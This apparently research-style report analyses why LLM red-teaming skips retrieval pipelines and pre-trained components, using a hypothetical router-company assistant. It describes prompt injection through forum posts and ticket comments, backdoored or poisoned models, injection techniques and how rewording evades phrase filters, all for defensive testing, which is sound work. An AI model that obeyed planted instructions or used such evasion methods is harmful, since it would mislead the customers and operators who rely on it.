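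Interviews with red-teamers suggest a similar focus. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. Several described the job as getting a model to produce harmful content before the public could. At a large social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team discussed only those words. However, one tester at an outsourcing firm mentioned contaminating data. The sample also leans towards harmful content because Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories, where the risk was defective cloth rather than harm to users.

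Published exercises with human testers fit the same pattern. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts these exercises by what the participants did, listing 17 under prompting and four under evaluation. Some of the prompts may have been instructions placed in documents for a model to find, so the list doesn't prove that all 17 left out retrieval.

A lack of known attacks can't explain the gap, since researchers have published dozens of papers on attacking RAG systems alone.

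### Access to the index and the weights

Outside testers often can't see enough of the system. In the Singapore pilot, confidentiality, privacy or security rules made five of the 17 applications harder to test, sometimes by restricting access to system prompts or to the application itself. Testers of four applications couldn't trace what happened inside the pipeline. Ten testing firms used their own platforms, which were hard to install inside a client's network in the time available.

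These problems are well documented, but the pilot was mainly about accuracy and reliability, so it is an inference that they also prevent testers from attacking retrieval. Neither an attacker nor a tester needs access to the index to plant a document. For example, anyone can post on the router company's forum. A tester needs access only to prove that the post reached the prompt, which the company's first test of the ticket comments did not prove.

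Lack of access limits some companies' testing of pre-trained components more than others'. A company that rents a model through an API never receives the weights, so it can't search them for a backdoor. The router company has the files for five of its six components, all except the safety filter, so lack of access doesn't justify leaving those five untested.

Training data is harder to get than weights. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting on software supply chains for people in government. Participants said the data behind the models they used was not public, and they were unsure how to work around this. If a publisher releases a model's weights but not its training data, a customer can look for signs of poisoning but can't inspect the documents that might have caused it.

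### Divided responsibility

The helpdesk team runs the router company's ticket system, the web team runs the forum, and the developers run the index. A contractor trained the adapter, and the purchasing department chose the safety filter. The security team ordered the red-team exercise but controls none of these parts. Testing the wiki would require the web team to allow hostile forum posts, the developers to supply retrieval logs, and someone to take responsibility for the nightly job that connects the forum to the index.

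In a survey by HiddenLayer (2026), 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer sells model scanning and automated attack testing, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help. Its press release describes a sample of 250 IT and security leaders, but its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to more than 500 security professionals. Even if the 73% is accurate, the survey doesn't show that these conflicts caused anyone to skip a test.

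The testers are also divided. As described earlier, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* by Sinha and colleagues compares AI and cyber red-teaming papers. The table applies that comparison to the router company.

| Stage | What it would involve at the router company | 99 papers on AI red teams | 69 papers on cyber red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Agreeing whether the wiki and the adapter are in scope | None | Some |
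| Scanning | Finding the nightly job and the old test API | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis | Working out that a forum post can reach the prompt | None | Some |
| Exploiting conventional software | Crashing the parser with a malformed file | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | Getting the model to follow a planted instruction | All | None |

An AI red team that begins with the last stage will attack the interface the client provides, usually a prompt box. A cyber red team might discover the nightly job and check whether a forum user could take over the wiki's server, but it might not check whether that user could give instructions to the language model. An attack through the forum needs the skills of both teams.

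The separation between the two literatures is documented, but how it affects what companies test is an inference, because an AI team may have agreed on a scope with its client and not thought it worth publishing.

Specialists may also be hard to find. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites a 2025 count of 66 companies providing AI security services and 960 providing software security. A later study found 111 AI security companies, so the market is small but growing quickly.

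### Tools and habits built around prompts

One of the best-documented reasons retrieval pipelines and upstream components are left out is that most automated red-teaming tools send a prompt and judge the reply. Sinha and colleagues describe the open-source tools available in 2025 as highly centred on the model, with little attention to the software around it. Many were research code that nobody maintained regularly. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* warns that frameworks for automating prompts can handle only certain kinds of input. They are not enough, for example, if an attacker finds a way to send text to the model that bypasses its guardrails entirely.

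*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) shows how convenient such tools have become. It describes a product from the security company Dreadnode that lets users type what to test in ordinary language. In the case study, the tool tested one of Meta's Llama models against 68 goals, such as producing harmful or biased text. The tool chose among three attack methods and several ways of disguising a request, while a second model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The user wrote no code, and according to the paper's subtitle, the work drops from weeks to hours.

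The target was a bare model that accepted prompts directly. To test the router company's ticket comments, a tool would have to carry out every step from filing the ticket to checking the retrieval log, and each step depends on the company's own software. A vendor therefore can't sell one tool that automates these steps for every company, though testers can write a connector for each system.

This means that attack success rates on prompts take much less work to produce than results for a retrieval pipeline. In the Singapore pilot, many of the tests took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and deciding what to test left limited time for running the tests. A team with a week left can report thousands of attacks on the chat window or perhaps a few dozen comments followed through five layers, and the first result looks more impressive. Prompt testing is documented to take little work,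 but nobody has measured how often this determines what teams test. Sinha and colleagues cite a related criticism that researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) pursue small gains in success rate and pay less attention to the harm that would follow.

Practitioners' habits also help explain the omission. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), another interview study, found that practitioners' training shaped what they meant by red-teaming. Some saw it as a language-processing problem, such as detecting offensive content or contradictions in a dialogue. Someone with that background would have little reason to think of a reranker as a target. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had already questioned what the term meant and how the practice related to conventional red-teaming.

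Clients' priorities have a similar effect. In the Singapore pilot, the risks that concerned most deployers were inaccurate answers, breaches of industry rules, and unsafe content. A tester can look for all three in the application's replies.

Companies also often red-team a product just before its release, Ren and colleagues found. By then the router company would already have chosen its embedding model and paid for its adapter, and replacing either could delay the launch. Management may not welcome bad news then. One tester in the study recalled that his leaders furiously ordered the red team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. This is a single anecdote, but many companies probably have the same incentive.

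### Live documents and contracts

Planting a test document in a live corpus puts real customers at risk. Suppose the router company gets 3,000 questions a day and 2% of them concern the fault described in a planted wiki article. Up to 60 customers a day could then receive an answer influenced by the test, even after the testers delete the forum post they used to plant the article.

This is a plausible reason for leaving retrieval out, but it is an inference from how these systems work, and the surveys and interviews described here don't report anyone giving it. The team can also avoid the problem by using a copy of the system, as it did for the ticket comments. The copy costs money, and it has to include the parts that are awkward to copy. If the developers copy the index but not the nightly job, the testers will have to put the article straight into the wiki and won't test the route a real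 attacker would use.

Contracts and usage policies can also limit testing. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect people who do security research in good faith. A tester who attacks a rented model could lose the account or face legal action. In conventional cybersecurity, rules of engagement usually settle this in advance by setting out what testers may and may not attack and who has to report a flaw. Sinha and colleagues want clients and AI companies to adopt the same practice, with legal protection for testers who stay within the rules.

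The policies are documented, but they can explain only part of the gap. The router company needs permission to test the vendor's safety filter, but not to plant a comment in its own ticket system or search open weights on its own computers. It can't alter a chip supplier's website to see whether the crawler picks up hidden instructions, but it can point a test crawler at a copy of the page on its own server.

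### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act may not fill these gaps, because it regulates models and applications separately and places the two sets of duties on different companies.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The required adversarial tests are of the model, so a provider can comply without seeing the documents that a customer's application retrieves.

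Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces its list of particular attacks. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against the manipulation of training data (data poisoning) and of "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

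Article 15 is broader than Article 55, but it still doesn't name every part of a RAG system. A poisoned document in an index isn't training data, because the model reads it only when answering a question. It could count as an input designed to cause mistakes, and the general duty to resist outsiders should cover it in any case. But a provider that followed the list of named attacks literally might test the training set and forget the retrieval corpus. Article 15 also asks for "measures", which could mean a signature check or a filter rather than red-teaming.

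The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The router company's assistant only helps people with their routers, so it probably isn't high-risk, in which case Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even after 2027. The publisher of its chat model may have duties under Article 55 if the model is large enough. Neither article would require anyone to attack the company's wiki, its retriever or its free embedding model. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require the company to keep customers' tickets secure, but they don't specify an adversarial test of a retrieval pipeline either.

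### When a customer can rely on its suppliers

Leaving a component out of a red-team exercise can be sensible. If 1,000 companies use the same embedding model and a thorough examination takes 40 hours, they would spend 40,000 hours repeating work that its publisher could do once. The publisher would probably also do it better than a customer with one security engineer, because it has the training data and knows how it trained the model.

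Some companies pay for popular models and leave vulnerabilities to the companies that maintain them, according to participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025). Another participant warned companies that prompt injection "is *your* problem". These views are compatible because a supplier can examine the weights for all its customers but can't know that one of them copies forum posts into a trusted wiki.

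An attack isn't always the best way to test a pre-trained model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recommends that users of pre-trained models check signatures or checksums, audit third-party contributions, scan for malicious code and run the model in isolation before deploying it. Examining the model's files works better than sending prompts for finding an instruction added to a chat template or a backdoor with a rare trigger.

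Inspection works well for faults visible in the component itself, such as an altered file, a faulty template or a wrong permission, but badly when the result depends on how the model responds. Nobody can tell from reading the prompt-assembly code how often the model will follow an instruction in a retrieved comment, so someone has to test it on the running system.

Relying on a supplier is reasonable if the supplier tested the same file that the customer runs, looked for the threat that concerns the customer, and has tested again since the last change. The customer must also trust the supplier, or somebody who has checked its work, because a supplier's test report is worthless if the supplier planted the backdoor. A fix at one company may also not help the customers of another. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes how researchers found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI, which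 fixed the problem, yet Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Reputation is weak evidence, though customers may have little else to go on. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at another industry meeting found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust. Good benchmark scores don't show that a model is trustworthy. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes how someone could publish a fine-tuned model that performs very well but has a hidden, targeted backdoor that conventional penetration tests might miss.

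Suppliers could provide much better evidence. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that they measure a model's resistance to poisoning before release, and sign and record both the weights and the training data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* lists questions for suppliers, such as how they check the integrity of third-party components, how they authenticate and log updates, and whether they keep the logs needed to investigate an incident. The router company could combine these ideas into a list of what to ask suppliers for.

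| Supplier's claim | Evidence the customer would need |
|---|---|
| This is the file we tested | A signed hash that matches the file in production |
| We checked the parts we obtained from others | The name and version of each part, and the method used to check it |
| We searched for backdoors | The types of trigger covered, and the detection rate on models with known backdoors |
| The model resists poisoning | The number of poisoned examples that changed its behaviour in tests |
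| Our updates are safe | Notice of each change, a version log and the results of new tests |
| We will help after an incident | A contractual duty to report it and to keep the relevant logs |

A large customer can demand much of this in a contract, but a small one may have to accept what the supplier publishes. Independent assessment could help both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. But a free embedding model may come from a hobbyist or university group, which those assessments would not cover and which has no contract with its users.

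Customers also have to act on what they learn. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) searched public source code for models with known vulnerabilities and found more than 21,000 uses in over 5,000 repositories, despite public security warnings. Some of that code may be old or experimental, and the count doesn't show how much of it anyone runs. Still, the results show that a vulnerable model can stay in users' code after a supplier or researcher has published the problem.

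Suppliers could give the router company evidence for at most five of the 14 units that the first exercise left untested: the chat model, the embedding model, the reranker, the tokenizer with its template and the safety filter. The contractor made the adapter for this company alone, so no other customer shares the cost of testing it. The old test API and the seven retrieval units are the company's responsibility, because no supplier has the same combination of documents, permissions and code. If the company accepts a supplier's evidence for a component, it should list that component separately as "relied on supplier", with the date and version, and leave it out of the count of units its own team tested.

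## Whether higher coverage finds more weaknesses

The router company has the budget for one more exercise. It could pay the team to attack some of the 14 units that the first exercise left untested, or to send more messages through endpoints the team already knows. Choosing new units makes sense only if wider testing finds weaknesses that more testing in the same places would miss. Programmers long made a similar assumption about code coverage, but the evidence for it is mixed.

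### Code coverage and the number of tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the developer-written tests for five large Java programs. They used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each copy with one small deliberate error, and measured a suite's effectiveness by counting the faulty copies it detected.

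Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with higher coverage detected more errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But suites with higher coverage also contained more tests. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For one program it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for another from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage gave almost the same results as statement coverage. The researchers concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective, and they advised against using coverage as a target.

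Six years later, Holmes and seven other researchers criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath et al., 2020). They pointed out that developers write tests to check something, and the number of tests follows from that, whereas the method fixes the number first and then picks tests at random. Fixing the size can also hide a real relationship between coverage and fault detection. If nine in ten suites of a given size detect a fault, the correlation between the two can't exceed about 0.58, however closely they are related.

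In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults. They built test suites by adding only tests that raised coverage, and these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. However, many suites that detected a fault stopped detecting it when the researchers removed tests without reducing coverage.

Coverage therefore seems useful for choosing the next test, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the finished set of tests. The router company can reasonably use its list of untested units to plan the next exercise, but its 30% coverage doesn't mean its testing is half as good as that of a company with 60%. It should also allow for the number of attempts, since an exercise that covers more units usually involves more attempts. At the website chat's success rate of 0.3%, another 500 messages would probably have produced one or two successes,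 whereas 500 attempts on the model server produced 40.

### Neurons and attacker techniques

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of code run for every input and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A test covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a threshold. Its program searches for inputs that activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A standard test set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left a lot unexplored.

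Neuron coverage seemed much easier to achieve in other experiments. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites one in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour still turned up after coverage reached 100%. The threshold for counting a neuron as covered may explain part of the difference. *DeepXplore* used 0.25 in one experiment, while *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as covered if its value is positive.

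Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more defects in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing attack algorithms to produce inputs that activated more neurons. The resulting test suites detected fewer defects, and the inputs looked less natural. The same problem can arise in an LLM system if testers count something that has little to do with its weaknesses, such as the number of units their messages merely reach.

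Security vendors advertise how many techniques their products detect from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. *How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., 2024) examined such claims using the detection rules of three commercial products and one public collection. Many techniques couldn't be turned into detection rules, so 100% coverage isn't a sensible goal. The paper also compared the rules for 37 specific threats and found that products did not consistently label the same threat with the same technique. Two products that claim to cover the same technique can therefore detect different attacks.

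The router company's inventory has the same weakness. One team might plant 20 versions of the same forum post in the wiki, and another might plant 20 posts that each work differently. Both could report that they had tested the wiki for false answers.

### Broad and narrow searches for prompt injections

*AutoPI* provides some of the most direct evidence on LLMs. Its attack program uses PIAtlas, a catalogue that sorts prompt injections by how the planted text is constructed, for example as a claim of authority, an imitation error message or a switch to another language. PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

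The program can search broadly or narrowly. In a broad search, it tries one well-known injection, has a language model write a new one for each sub-technique, and then writes up to three variants of each new one that failed. This takes up to 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario, though the program stops at the first success. In a narrow search, it only rewrites the well-known injection. The comparison uses the same target, attacking model and maximum number of attempts for both searches, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of equal size.

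The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 scenarios from version 1.2.2 of AgentDojo. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the narrow search succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios and the broad search in 42.9%. But the broad search found more kinds of weakness, as its successes used 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 20 for the narrow search.

The study also ran attack programs by other researchers. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it collected beforehand, and Climbing the Hill uses a model trained to write injections.

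| Attack | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | Scenarios with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, broad search | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, narrow search | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

More than 99% of the successful injections in Climbing the Hill included a claim to some kind of authority. A company that chose its tool by success rate would pick this tool and never learn that the model was also vulnerable to encoded text, fictional framing and instructions in another language. The broad search had gaps too, since three techniques worked only when the other researchers' programs used them.

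Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. In the table, PIMiner had 32 attempts per scenario and the narrow search had 601. A single PIMiner attempt takes more than 20 times as much computing power, so the table fairly compares what each program can do with the same amount, but it doesn't show which is more likely to succeed on a given attempt. The techniques come from longer runs, in which the other programs used more than their equal share of computing power.

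The broad search's lead also depends on how many successes are compared. In samples of 98 successes each, it covered 22.9 techniques on average, and PIMiner covered 20.4. On a smaller benchmark with 41 scenarios, PIMiner succeeded in 16 and the broad search in 14, and PIMiner's successes covered more techniques because each of its injections combined several. On Claude Haiku 5.5, no program succeeded in more than six of the 97 scenarios tried, which is too few to compare the programs reliably.

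The evaluation may also be circular, because the researchers who built AutoPI wrote the catalogue that both guides the search and measures its coverage. To reduce this risk, they had another model label every successful injection from its text alone. They also measured how different the injections were without using the catalogue. By that measure, the broad search did best in scenarios where the well-known injection had failed, but PIMiner matched or beat it across all scenarios.

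*AutoPI* also cites a result from other work that supports broad testing. A tool called ASPIRE found 81 distinct vulnerabilities when it only explored new attacks and 24 when it only refined ones that worked, although exploring had the lower success rate (40.0% against 45.5%). A second cited result, from Google, shows that a broad search can miss much of the danger if it tries a technique only a few times. A general attacker with 150 attempts broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, but an attacker restricted to one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, broke it in 64%.

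All of these results concern different ways of writing an injection. In AutoPI's experiments, the benchmark fixes where the planted text goes, so the program never has to get a document through an import job or past a reranker. The router company needs a comparison between spreading the same number of attempts over a few parts of a real system and over many, and nobody seems to have published one. The results for techniques make it plausible that testing more parts would also find more kinds of weakness, but they don't prove it.

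### A category that only looked covered

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications is a list of major risks that companies sometimes claim to cover. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested which defences deal with which risks by sending 17 attacks, from five of the ten categories, to small programs that imitate LLM applications. Each program had different defences. One had a filter that refused messages containing suspicious phrases. Another had usage limits on reply length, model choice and requests per second. A third had both the filter and the limits, along with access checks on tools and a filter for leaked credentials.

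The table shows how often the scanner saw each program misbehave. One attack could produce several findings, and ten repetitions gave identical results.

| Category | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
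| Excessive resource use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits appeared to stop prompt injection only because the scanner sent its attacks too quickly. The program rejected the later attacks for exceeding five requests per second. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 attack prompts more slowly, the limits blocked none of them.

The phrase filter also did much worse on the larger set. It had prevented all findings from the original six prompt injections, but it blocked only 4 of the 20 in the new set (20%). Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each prompt in five ways, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 rewritten injections. For prompts that tried to extract the system prompt, the number blocked fell from 2 of 8 to 0 of 40. Rewording made the filter less effective, but trying more attacks had already exposed most of the problem. A team that tested only the first six injections could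 have reported no prompt injection findings.

Maiorano's programs mostly echoed their input, so the numbers don't indicate how well real applications would do. The samples are also small, so the true share of original injections the filter would block could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. When he put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter, the block rates did not change, and he concluded that the model's safety training had added nothing measurable in this test. But he counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained a standard refusal phrase or the server rejected the request, so he may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

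Maiorano's test left out five categories, including supply chain, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. He explains that his programs had no component registry, training data or retrieval index to attack. But a company that ran the same attacks and advertised "OWASP Top 10 coverage" would not have tested for most of the risks to its retrieval pipeline and pre-trained components.

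### Estimating what is still undiscovered

Testers can use the rate at which new weaknesses appear to decide whether to continue. Suppose the team makes 200 varied attempts through the website chat. Most fail, and the successes reveal 12 types of weakness, of which six appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type at

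*types seen exactly once* / *attempts* = 6/200 = 3%

To see why, take any one of the 200 attempts and ask whether it revealed a type that the other 199 did not. The answer is yes for exactly six of them, or 3%. More formally, suppose that each attempt reveals at most one type, and reveals type *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* attempts is Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives

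Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the chance that an attempt reveals a type that *n* − 1 others have missed.

The estimate can help the company decide where to test next. If 100 attempts through the ticket comments revealed ten types exactly once, the chance of a new type there would be about 10%, and further attempts would be more likely to find one in the comments than in the chat. The figures are rough. With only six types seen exactly once in the chat, the true chance there could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The figures also don't show how harmful the unknown types are or how many remain. A 3% chance could come from ten unknown types that each appear in 0.3% of attempts, or from 300 that each appear in 0.01%.

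The calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, but a real attacker is free to change method. In AutoPI's narrow search, all 20 successful techniques had appeared by the 100th attempt per scenario, and more than 400 further attempts revealed no others. The broad search then found 12 more techniques that worked on the same model. A tester who saw only the narrow search would have been right that more rewriting was pointless, but would also have had good reason to think, mistakenly, that the search had found nearly all of the model's weaknesses.

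The estimate also covers only the parts that the attempts reached. The 3% for the website chat does not measure what a planted supplier page might do, because no chat message puts one in the index. For a component that nobody has attacked, the formula gives 0/0. It is therefore best to calculate the estimate separately for each unit and leave it blank where there were no attempts.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide weaknesses into types. If they merged the six types seen once into two broader types seen three times each, the estimate would fall from 3% to zero without further testing.

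### Raising the figure without better testing

Once a coverage figure becomes a target, a team can raise it in ways that have little to do with finding weaknesses. The router company's first exercise tested 6 of 20 units. Without one useful new test, the company could report any of these figures instead:

| Change | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/20 | 30% |
| Leave out the pre-trained components | 6/14 | 43% |
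| Split the website chat into six units, one for each topic | 11/25 | 44% |
| Count all retrieval units as one and all pre-trained components as another | 6/8 | 75% |
| Make one attempt on each untested unit | 20/20 | 100% |

The fourth row works because the team tested the wiki, which would make the whole retrieval pipeline count as tested. Coarse units aren't necessarily dishonest. A manager might find "knowledge base" a natural entry and never learn that it includes seven untested parts. Weighting can have a similar effect, as it did in the audit of public benchmarks.

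The last row takes only 14 attempts, which would provide almost no evidence, since one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. With token tests like these, a team can mark a difficult unit as covered in minutes and spend the rest of its time on the chat window.

More sophisticated measures can be gamed too. *AutoPI* cites research in which attack programs were rewarded for varied injections and learned to change capital letters or add irrelevant opening words. The software that measured variety counted these injections as different, although they used the same technique. Counting techniques instead prevents this, but a team can still choose a catalogue of techniques that makes its coverage look high.

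Coverage figures can still be worth publishing because they show what hasn't been tested. Inozemtseva and Holmes didn't reject coverage for programs, because a test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. Similarly, red-teaming can't find weaknesses in the company's six pre-trained components if it never tests them. Their coverage is 0%, and it stays at 0% if the company splits them into 12 units, merges them into one or gives the chat model ten times the weight of the tokenizer. The company can avoid reporting 0% only by testing something in the group or leaving the whole group out of the report. A reader who knows that the assistant runs on a downloaded model can notice the omission and ask about it.
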